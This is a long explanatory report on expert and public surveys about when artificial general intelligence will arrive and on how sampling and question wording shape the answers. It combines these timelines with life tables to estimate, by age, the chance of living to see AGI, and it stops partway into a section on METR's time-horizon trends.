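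The AGI question avoids this mistake because the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panelists would agree. But an expert could still think that the first AGI will appear in 2040 and that most colleagues will not admit it until 2045.

### Smaller polls of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed 475 people for a panel report published in 2025. It asked whether scaling up present methods, which means giving the same kinds of models more data and computing power, would produce AGI, and 76% thought this unlikely. Those respondents could still expect new methods to produce AGI by 2035, so the result doesn't show that they think AGI is far off. The survey also predates most of the agents that have since impressed researchers.

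In another survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI. That question had no date either. Because it used the word "inevitably", the researchers who didn't agree could include some who think AGI is very likely but that nothing in research is inevitable.

Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, about a month after Astra's release. Participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that had not been peer reviewed. According to Playtech, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Four people (3.9%) thought it was impossible. If everyone else expected a later date or was unsure, the median respondent expected AGI between 2029 and 2031, about twenty years earlier than the median LEAP expert's forecast.

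Several things could explain the difference. Cybernews used a much looser definition, and its respondents had seen Astra and the claims that AGI had arrived, which the LEAP panelists hadn't in the spring. Cybernews also polled only 103 people, and nothing suggests that it picked them at random. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share who think AGI exists could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

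The definition probably matters most. Cybernews also asked about artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% said that already exists, so at least 17 of the 23 people who said AGI is here did not say the same of superintelligence. Many of them would presumably agree with their colleagues that HLMI has not arrived.

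The same poll found that 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. A smaller share doubted current methods than in the AAAI survey, but the questions and respondents were different, so the change could easily be an artifact. Of the 103 respondents, 68 said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 said it needs a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. Some of them may think the breakthrough has already happened. The rest must expect it within five years, which is optimistic.

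### Who answers and who is missing

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. If those 1,580 people were a random tenth of the field, their answers would be very close to everyone's. But when few people reply, a small difference in willingness to reply can distort the result a great deal. For example, if half the field expected HLMI by 2042, and 12% of that half replied but only 8% of the other half did, the overall response rate would be 10%, but 60% of the answers would come from people who expect HLMI by 2042.

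Grace argues that a response rate of 10–15% is normal for this kind of survey. She cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. She also compares her 2023 survey favorably with one published by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, which reached about 50% more people but had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. Grace is defending her own work, and her criticism of the exclusions is weaker now that the 2024 AI Impacts survey has dropped 23% of its responses. The AI Impacts survey had a clear reason for doing so, though, and O'Donovan's exclusions are hard to judge without knowing the reason for them.

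Her stronger evidence comes from who took part in 2023. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the content of the later questions didn't drive many away. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and the response rates were similar. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or something comparably bad, the same as the whole group.

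Most of these checks were designed to answer critics who say that worried researchers inflate the risk figures, and they are less informative about dates. Researchers who think talk of AGI is silly might ignore an invitation about "the future of AI progress", which would make the average predicted date too early without affecting any of the checks on risk. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so. Only twelve responded, and two of them said they wanted to prevent such research from leading to campaigns to slow AI progress or to attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

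In the 2023 survey by Grace's team, two groups responded less often than average. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who did their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. As a group they expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

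The most important people missing from the surveys are probably researchers at the companies that build the strongest models. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents them, because those companies have published less and less at the venues it draws on. These researchers see new systems months before anyone else, and their leaders give some of the earliest dates for AGI. But a missing group has to be large as well as unusual to change an average much. Suppose the average chance given for HLMI by 2042 is 50%, and company researchers, who put it at 90%, provide 5% of the answers but should provide 20%. Everyone else's average must then be about 48%. Giving company researchers their full 20% would raise the overall average to about 56%. The year in which the average reaches 50% would then be earlier, but probably not by decades.

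Interviews are a poor substitute for surveys. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded 22 conversations about the dangers of AI with people who work or have worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12 of them. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to take part, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

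Respondents' views on how fast AI should develop offer a rough check on whether campaigners dominate a survey's sample. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose a slower one. A sample full of worried people would favor slower development more strongly. The Cybernews sample may have been warier. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which seems to cover the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The difference may instead reflect a shift in opinion across the field during the two years of security incidents and warnings between the surveys.

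Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, even if everyone invited responds, since someone who thought AI was going nowhere would probably have studied something else. AI researchers also know more about models than about the jobs the models would have to do, and the question about full automation depends on knowledge of those jobs. Publishing a conference paper on image recognition doesn't qualify someone to say when a machine could run a care home.

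### How far individual researchers disagree

The group's average forecast is a poor guide to what any one researcher thinks. When AI Impacts plotted individual answers from 2023 as thin lines behind the average, the lines spread widely. The average curve reached a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which could have happened if every researcher had given it a 10% chance by then, or if one in ten had been certain of it and the others had ruled it out.

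LEAP's results show the same two kinds of uncertainty. The median expert's 25% year is 2039 and 75% year is 2065, a 26-year range that reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty. Experts also differ widely from one another. In 2025 the institute asked them for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. The same two groups expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% and 10%, respectively, of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040.

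Grace concludes from disagreements like these that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, but that their combined judgment could still be good. Averaging helps when people's errors are independent, because estimates that are too early offset those that are too late. AI researchers' errors are probably not very independent. They read the same papers, use the same models and hear the same announcements, and their average HLMI date moved 12 years in fourteen months. Averaging 2,778 answers can't remove a mistake that most of the researchers share.

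## What the public says when surveyed

Americans expect AGI either much sooner than AI researchers do or somewhat later, depending on the question. In 2023 the median American said that "AGI" was two years away. In spring 2026 forecasters asked when AI would be able to finish a particular kind of programming task, and the public's median date was seven years later than the experts'. Most polls about AI ask whether it is moving too fast, will take jobs or could wipe people out, rather than when AGI will arrive, and people can fear AI without thinking AGI is close.

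### Polls that ask for a date

The two-year answer comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people regard AI minds. In 2023, it asked a nationally representative sample of American adults when three kinds of AI would be created. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both "human-level AI" and superintelligence. The institute didn't define the terms because it wanted a baseline of how people understand them. Most researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for roughly the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't know what AGI meant. Some may have thought it meant AI in general use. Few people in the field thought AGI had arrived by 2025. At the end of 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, who were given a written definition, expected AGI in August 2032.

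In a poll that did define its terms, respondents gave dates almost as early. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of American adults expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm, Bryson Gillette, gives the descriptions that respondents read. It describes expert-level AI as pursuing complex goals by itself and able to "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", such as running a research project from start to finish or carrying out a business plan over several years.

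The survey's descriptions of AI may have led people to give earlier dates. They read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow in months or even weeks. Someone who had never thought about the subject could reasonably conclude that both were close. Respondents then chose between "already exists", five ranges of years, "never" and "not sure". Three of the five ranges lay within ten years, so a person with no firm view who picked from the middle of the list would have given an early date. But few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so they weren't simply repeating what they had read.

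In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, which used a loose definition of AGI, 46.6% of researchers said that AGI already existed or would within two years. That is close to the public's 49% a year earlier, which suggests that the early dates are due more to a loose or unfamiliar definition than to the public's lack of expertise.

The public also gave early dates before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their definition, given in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, requires machines to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human (today)". This is easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition, which covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. The median respondent put the chance at 54% by 2028. AI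 researchers surveyed in 2016, under the stricter definition, had given a 50% chance by 2061.

YouGov (2026) asked Americans how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people", without specifying when. One in ten said it already was, and another 44% thought it very or somewhat likely. In a 2018 Brookings Institution poll listed by AI Impacts, a quarter of respondents weren't sure how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years.

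| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | 2018 | 2,021 people, online | How likely robots are to take over most human activities within 30 years | 52% very or somewhat likely, 23% not very likely, 25% not sure |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Published 2019 | US adults | Chance of high-level machine intelligence in 10, 20 and 50 years | Median of 54% by 2028 |
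| Sentience Institute | 2023 | US adults, nationally representative | When AGI will be created, with no definition | Median of two years |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults, by text message and online panel | When expert-level AI will be developed, after a description | 49% within two years |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens, online panel | How likely AI is eventually to become more intelligent than people | 10% already is, 44% likely, 27% unlikely, 19% not sure |

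None of these polls asks people whether they expect AGI in their own lifetime. The 2018 Brookings poll came closest by asking about the next 30 years, since someone who was 40 then will be 70 in 2048. Bryson Gillette's longest option, "more than 20 years", is too broad to help because it covers both 2050 and 2150. It also implies very different chances of seeing AGI for a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old.

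### What people expect AI to do in ten years

YouGov also avoided the term AGI in its spring 2026 survey by asking about particular jobs. For each of 22 abilities, it asked how AI compares now with people who do the work professionally, and how it will compare "a decade from now". Each respondent saw 15 of the 22, chosen at random.

| Ability | AI is at least as good now | AI will be at least as good in ten years | Not sure about ten years |
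|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% | 16% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% | 22% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% | 16% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% | 16% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% | 22% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% | 22% |

Americans as a group expect AI in 2036 to be able to do roughly what they think it can do today, with a large change only in driving. The survey's margin of error is nearly four points for the full sample and larger for questions that only some respondents saw, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. People who follow the technology closely expect AI to improve over the next decade, even if they expect AGI only after 2050. Many respondents were probably not making a forecast. They may have decided whether a computer ought to do a certain kind of work, and then given much the same answer for both dates.

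These answers are hard to reconcile with the early dates. Bryson Gillette's description of expert-level AI includes executing a business plan over several years. Yet only a third of Americans told YouGov that AI would match professionals at running a business by 2036, while half had told Bryson Gillette that expert-level AI would exist by 2027. Some of the 22% who weren't sure may have leaned towards yes, and the samples were different, but a ten-year deadline should attract more agreement than a two-year one. People seem to accept a general claim about AI more readily than the specific claims it implies.

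Expectations of AI have also fallen. In YouGov's earlier results on the same question, 57% expected AI to be better than professional translators in a decade and 44% expected it to be better at creating software. By spring 2026, those figures were 45% and 37%. A YouGov article on 30 tasks gave a similar early figure for translation, 55%. More people now say they aren't sure, but that explains at most half of the drop on translation. AI became much better at both tasks over the same period. People may expect less of it because they have used it and seen its mistakes, or because they like it less than they did.

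In June 2026, 29% of American workers told YouGov that AI could definitely or probably do most other people's jobs as well as those people do, which is close to saying that AGI exists. Only 23% said the same about their own job. Most people know their own work far better than anyone else's, so the lower figure is better informed.

### The same questions for experts and the public

LEAP gives the best comparison between the public and experts, because the Forecasting Research Institute asks both groups the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, the median member of the public expected that by 2037 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

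The groups hardly disagreed about the near future. The public expected the longest task AI could complete at that success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, while the experts said 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's median answers to the two questions, taken together, imply that the horizon would double about once every seven years after 2026. The experts' answers imply a doubling roughly every three years, and the superforecasters' a doubling in less than two. METR's recent measurements imply about four months. Even the superforecasters' answers therefore imply a sharp slowdown, and the public's imply that progress would almost stop. These rates are rough, because medians from separate questions may come from different people.

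More likely, members of the public weren't thinking about growth rates. Someone who has never heard of time horizons might take eight hours to mean "a lot better than now" and answer with a date about ten years off. The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was too low before the survey closed, because the model that METR measured in May had already passed three hours.

The institute also asked all three groups to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8.

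| Group | Average forecast, summer 2025 | Average forecast, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |

The public's average barely changed, and the gap with the superforecasters' average doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. The public expects AI to matter a bit more than credit cards, while the experts expect it to matter about as much as electricity. The institute's article on the round gives an AGI date for the experts and the superforecasters but not for the public, so these answers only suggest that the public would put AGI, as LEAP defines it, later than the experts do.

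The gap between researchers and the public nearly disappeared on another question. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could feel and perceive things from its own point of view. This is different from AGI, because a system could do every job without feeling anything. But both groups got a definition and the same questions, half in fixed-year form and half in fixed-probability form.

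The public and AI researchers both gave 2030 as the year by which there would be a 10% chance of AI having subjective experience, and 2050 as the year by which the chance would be 50%. These dates may be too early, because people had to name a year for each probability and could not answer "never". When Dreksler and colleagues fitted curves to all the answers, they found no significant difference between the two groups' median forecasts. The groups differed most clearly on whether AI would ever have subjective experience. The median member of the public saw a 25% chance that it never would, compared with 10% for the median researcher.

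The same work shows how much a question's form can change the public's answers. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American expected sentient AI in five years. A year later, the median American surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues put the chance at 50% by 2050. The two questions use slightly different terms, but public opinion is unlikely to have moved by about two decades in a year.

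### Possible, near or dangerous

The many polls that newspapers report on whether Americans fear AI don't measure when Americans expect AGI. Whether AGI is possible, whether it is near and whether it would be dangerous are separate questions. A person might think AGI will arrive in 2090 and be a catastrophe, or that it will arrive next year and be wonderful.

Polls since September 2026 have found widespread concern that AI could threaten humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First ran for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Of those surveyed, 17% said that advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that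 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

People who give these answers must think very capable AI is at least possible, but they don't have to think it is near, since "eventually" could mean 2100. They could also be concerned without thinking extinction is likely, since a 5% chance of it would worry most people. Some respondents may be thinking of what people could do with AI. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

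Small changes in the sample can also look like changes of opinion. In 2023 the Sentience Institute found that 52% of Americans were concerned that AI might wipe out humanity. YouGov asked an almost identical question and found 37% in March 2025 and 45% in spring 2026. It seems more likely that the two pollsters reach different kinds of people than that concern fell by 15 points during two years of rapid progress and then regained about half of that.

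Polls on the speed of AI development don't show whether people expect artificial general intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. In 2023, a Sentience Institute survey found 49% for "too fast". The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 19% of the 2023 respondents said they were uncertain, while almost everyone in the later poll chose one of the three answers. Without the uncertain group, the 2023 figure is 60%. "Too fast" is also a judgment about what should happen, so someone who dislikes chatbots in schools can think AI is moving too fast and still expect it never to match a good teacher.

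In *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), Jones and Skiena asked more directly whether AGI is possible. They surveyed American adults in 2021 and again in 2023, and found that people had become more confident that an AGI system could be built. Opinion on whether anyone should build one hardly changed, with respondents weakly in favor both times. The comparison isn't perfect, because Google closed the survey service used in 2021 and the second sample came from another platform, Prolific.

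Most respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey thought that companies would build advanced AI. For expert-level AI, three quarters thought so, 15% thought that something would prevent it, and 10% weren't sure. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67%, 23% and 11%. The survey counted both technical failure and government action as prevention, so some of the 15% may think that expert-level AI is possible but that governments will stop it.

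### Age, education, use of AI and country

Bryson Gillette found that Americans aged 55 and over are slightly more likely than younger ones to think companies will build expert-level AI (79% against 72%). College graduates are more likely to think so than people without a degree (80% against 72%), and people in households earning over $100,000 are more likely to than those in households earning under $50,000 (82% against 67%). These gaps are moderate, and a large majority of each group expects expert-level AI. Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to expect it (73% and 72%).

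Young people are more negative about AI than older people, though they use it more. In the summer of 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 American adults about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years. Among those aged 18 to 29, 47% expected it to be negative and 11% positive. Among those aged 65 and over, 30% expected it to be negative and 21% positive. In February, Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) found the same pattern in expectations for the next 20 years. In the October poll, too, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60. These figures don't show that young people expect AGI later, because scepticism here mostly means expecting harm, and very capable AI could be harmful.

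Attitudes differ more by AI use than by age. In the same Annenberg survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected a negative impact. Among people who used it many times or almost every day, 29% expected a negative impact and 29% a positive one. Non-users were also three times as likely to be unsure (15% against 5%). The survey can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether people who dislike AI avoid it.

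Almost all of the polls that ask for a date are American. Surveys elsewhere tend to measure attitudes. Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025 for its annual study of opinion on AI, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the AI institute at Stanford University. Stanford HAI also reports on a Pew survey in 25 countries, in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) covers the views of the public, young people, students and employers on AI and work. Views on work or regulation don't show whether people expect AGI by 2040, so people in other countries may or may not share the early dates that Americans give.

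### Why the public and the experts differ

The public gives earlier dates than the experts when a question uses a broad term, and later dates when it describes a specific ability. Unfamiliarity with the terms explains the early dates fairly well, since the median American in 2023 expected AGI three years before human-level AI. It doesn't explain the late dates, because LEAP's questions described exactly what the AI system would have to do.

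A more general lack of knowledge about AI might explain the late dates. Bryson Gillette gave its respondents a short test on what current AI can do. Of those with high scores, 86% expected companies to build expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those with low scores. The test is partly circular, because people who underrate current AI will score badly and will naturally expect less of it. The pattern was weaker when people rated their own knowledge. Expert-level AI was expected by 65% of those who claimed no knowledge, 78% of those who claimed a working knowledge and 71% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge.

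The results of Dreksler and colleagues fit this explanation better. Publishing papers on machine learning gives people little special insight into whether a machine could feel pain, and the researchers' dates on that subject matched the public's. Many of the LEAP experts probably knew METR's measurements before they answered the question about eight-hour tasks, and there the two groups differed by seven years. These are only two cases, but we would expect this pattern if the gap comes from information that only one group has.

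The public may also be slow to change its mind. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. People surprised by the speed of progress ought to raise their forecasts, but the public's average in LEAP rose by only 0.07 points in nine months. Perhaps people notice that chatbots have improved but don't connect this with how important AI will be in 2040.

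Dislike of AI is a weaker explanation for the public's lower expectations. The groups that like AI more do expect more of it. LEAP found that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But this pattern doesn't hold within the public. In Bryson Gillette's poll, the people with the highest knowledge scores were the most likely to expect expert-level AI and also the most worried about it. For example, 72% of them thought the risk of AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop AI, compared with 56% of those with low scores.

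Another possibility is that the experts are wrong because they have a stake in AI or chose the field out of enthusiasm for it. That would explain why experts expect more from AI than the public does, but not why superforecasters also expect more. Most superforecasters have no career in AI to protect, yet they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did. But their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 was a little below the experts', and enthusiasm could account for some of that difference.

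## How likely AGI is within your lifetime, by age

A timeline and a life table together give an estimate of how likely a person of a given age is to live to see AGI. The timeline gives the chance that AGI arrives in each future year. A life table records how many of 100,000 newborns reach each age, so it gives the chance that a person is still alive in that year. The calculation multiplies the two chances for every year and adds up the results:

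The probability that a person lives to see AGI is the sum, over all future years, of the probability that AGI arrives in that year multiplied by the probability that the person is alive then.

The survival figures below come from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates from 2023. Of 100,000 boys born, 97,162 reach the age of 30 and 91,565 reach 49, so a man of 30 has a 94.2% chance of reaching 49. A woman of 30 has a 97.0% chance. All the results are for a group that is half men and half women, and they start from 2026.

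### LEAP's timeline for a 30-year-old

LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional figures (25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065) by 80% gives overall probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% by the same dates, and 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% covers both AGI after 2100 and no AGI at all.

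The experts' answers don't show how the chance is spread between these dates. The simplest assumption is an even spread, which gives each of the 11 years from 2039 to 2050 1.8 percentage points. Someone who is 30 now would be 49 in 2045 and would have a 95.6% chance of being alive, so that year adds 1.7 points to the total. In 2080 the yearly chance is 0.57 points and the same person, at 84, would have a 47% chance of being alive, so that year adds 0.27 points.

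There is a shortcut for adding up 74 such years. When the yearly chance is constant over a stretch of years, the sum for that stretch equals the yearly chance times the number of those years the person can expect to live. A man of 30 can expect to live 47.5 more years. He has a 96.5% chance of reaching 43, when he could expect another 35.95. He can therefore expect to live 47.5 − 0.965 × 35.95 = 12.8 of the next 13 years.

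| Years | Chance AGI arrives in them | Chance per year | Years a 30-year-old can expect to live in them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.54% | 12.8 of 13 | 19.8% |
| 2039–2050 | 20% | 1.82% | 10.5 of 11 | 19.1% |
| 2050–2065 | 20% | 1.33% | 13.2 of 15 | 17.6% |
| 2065–2100 | 20% | 0.57% | 13.2 of 35 | 7.6% |

The total is 64% if the chance is spread evenly within each stretch. Any other spread would change it by at most about 10 percentage points. The total would be 54% if AGI could arrive only at the very end of each stretch, and 74% if it could arrive only at the very beginning.

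Multiplying the two medians is a larger worry, because they come from separate questions and their product can differ from the median of the experts' combined chances. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 30% and 80%, in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 24% and 76%, with a median of 25%. The real panel is much larger and the error is probably smaller, but measuring it would require the individual answers.

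LEAP's dates are also the dates by which most panelists would agree that AGI exists. If they agreed five years after AGI arrived, the 30-year-old's chance would rise from 64% to 68%, and a 70-year-old's would rise from 25% to 33%. The lag matters more to older people because they have fewer years left. The panel could also agree too early, in which case the chances would be lower.

### The AI Impacts timelines

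For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, the corresponding years are 2037 and 2116. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio gives only the 50% years, 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor. With one known point, we can only estimate earlier probabilities by drawing a straight line to it from the survey date.

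Some of the years these respondents forecast have already passed. With straight-line interpolation, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 7.5% chance of arriving in the three years to 2026. It didn't, so the calculation subtracts those 7.5 points from their 50% chance by 2047 and divides the result by 92.5%, which gives 46%. The same correction is smaller for the other AI Impacts timelines.

The remaining difficulty is estimating the chance of arrival after the 50% year. This hardly affects the figures for full automation, because its 50% year is 2116, when today's 10-year-olds will be 100. It matters a great deal for HLMI, because most people who are now 30 will still be alive in 2047, when the chance that it has arrived is only 50%. The lowest figure in each HLMI range below assumes that HLMI never arrives if it hasn't arrived by its 50% year. The highest assumes that the chance keeps growing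 at the same pace until it reaches 100%, in 2072 for the 2023 survey and 2060 for the 2024 survey.

The figure outside the brackets is based on the assumption that the chance of HLMI not having arrived keeps halving at a fixed interval, which is 24 years for the 2023 survey. It may be slightly too high, because if HLMI hasn't arrived by the 2050s, the respondents who expected it soon will have been wrong, and most of the remaining chance will come from those who expected a long wait.

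| Timeline | Aged 10 in 2026 | Aged 30 | Aged 50 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2024 survey | 91% (47–99%) | 82% (46–95%) | 66% (45–83%) | 42% (37–46%) |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | 84% (46–97%) | 73% (45–91%) | 56% (43–69%) | 33% (32–35%) |
| LEAP's AGI, 2026 | 75–77% | 64% | 48% | 25% |
| Full automation of labor, 2024 survey | 44–47% | 34% | 22% | 11% |
| Full automation of labor, 2023 survey | 38% | 28% | 19% | 10% |

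The ranges for 10-year-olds under LEAP and the 2024 full automation timeline reflect the same uncertainty about late dates, after 2100 and 2098 respectively.

The 2023 survey's two dates for full automation are 79 years apart, so estimates for the years between them rely heavily on the straight line connecting them. If full automation had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't already, the curve would never be more than about three points above the line. Only an extreme curve would change the estimates much. If the whole rise from 10% to 50% came immediately after 2037, a 30-year-old's chance would be 48%, and if it came just before 2116, the chance would be 8%. Even 48% is below 54%, the lowest figure that LEAP's dates allow for the same person, so the survey gives a lower chance than LEAP however one fills in the missing years.

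### Definition, survey and age

Based on the 2024 survey, a 30-year-old has an 82% chance of living to see HLMI and a 34% chance of living to see full automation of labor, a gap of 48 points. The gap between a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old is about as large, with a 91% chance of seeing HLMI for the younger and 42% for the older. A 10-year-old is about as likely to live to see full automation of labor as a 70-year-old is to live to see HLMI.

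The estimates differed less between survey rounds. From the 2023 round to the 2024 round, a 30-year-old's chance of living to see HLMI rose by nine percentage points, and the chance of living to see full automation rose by six.

The estimated chance of living to see HLMI depends more on how the question is framed than on the year of the survey. For a 30-year-old, the 2023 fixed-probability answers alone (a 50% chance within 17 years) give an 84% chance of seeing HLMI, and the fixed-year answers alone (a 50% chance within 34 years) give 61%. For a 70-year-old, the figures are 44% and 24%.

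In its reanalysis of the 2023 data, AI Impacts recommends pooling answers to the questions about tasks and occupations into a single estimate. Giving the two questions equal weight would put the 30-year-old's chance at about 50%. This is reasonable if respondents had the same event in mind and their answers differed only because of the wording. If they had different events in mind, the 50% figure doesn't estimate the chance of either one.

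At every age, the chance of living to see AGI on LEAP's timeline is between the chances of seeing HLMI and full automation. Someone who is now about 48 has an even chance on LEAP's timeline. A 50-year-old has roughly a two in three chance of seeing HLMI on the 2024 timeline, while even a 10-year-old has less than an even chance of seeing full automation on either of its timelines.

Under looser definitions, AGI within a lifetime looks even more likely. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll reported by Playtech, about two thirds of researchers said that AGI already existed or would within five years. The formula needs one person's probabilities for different dates, so it can't use this share of respondents. But if those researchers are right, most of today's 70-year-olds will live to see AGI, since about 89% of them will still be alive in 2031.

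### How far to trust the survival figures

The life table holds death rates at their 2023 level, but death rates have usually fallen over time. This makes little difference for a 70-year-old but makes the estimates too low for young people. At 2023 rates, about 18% of 20-year-olds would die before 67. In *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers Who Attain Age 20*, Maleh and Bosley (2023) use the Social Security Administration's projections instead and put the chance of dying between 20 and normal retirement age at 13%. Some of the difference is because they counted only insured workers, who are probably healthier than other people their age.

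A more careful calculation would use the death rates projected for the years each age group will live through, which actuaries call a cohort basis. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2023) gives American life expectancy on both this basis and the frozen one. The correction would be modest here. If a 30-year-old gained five years of life, all after 2065, their chance of living to see AGI under LEAP's timeline would rise by only about three percentage points, because the yearly chance of AGI is so low by then.

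The difference between the sexes is similar in size. Under LEAP's timeline, a 50-year-old woman has a 50% chance of seeing AGI, compared with 46% for a man of the same age.

The formula also treats a person's death and AGI's arrival as unrelated, but a large war could both kill many people and stop research, and AI that falls short of AGI could help people live longer. The HLMI timelines leave out the risk of such a war, since respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who sees a 10% chance that a disaster will soon end AI research for good would reduce the HLMI figures by a tenth, which lowers the 30-year-old's 82% to 74%.

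People whose health is much better or worse than average can estimate the year they will die and read the timeline at that year, which is quicker than the full calculation and needs no life table. An average 30-year-old can expect to live until about 2076, by which time LEAP's timeline gives a 66% chance of AGI, close to the 64% from the full calculation. The two methods agree to within three percentage points at all four ages. A 50-year-old with a serious illness who expects to live ten more years, until 2036, would have a 15% chance of seeing AGI, less than a third of the figure for an average 50-year-old.

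## Whether present methods are enough, and whether AI research now speeds itself up

The estimated odds of living to see AGI depend mostly on when people expect it to arrive, and much of the disagreement about that date is technical. People who forecast AGI within a few years usually assume that today's methods will keep working and that AI will do a growing share of AI research. Those who expect it after 2050 usually doubt at least one of these assumptions.

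### What the trends measure

METR measures an AI system's time horizon by giving it tasks that take humans a known or estimated amount of time, fitting a curve of its success rate against that time, and finding the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, estimates that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling in under four months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

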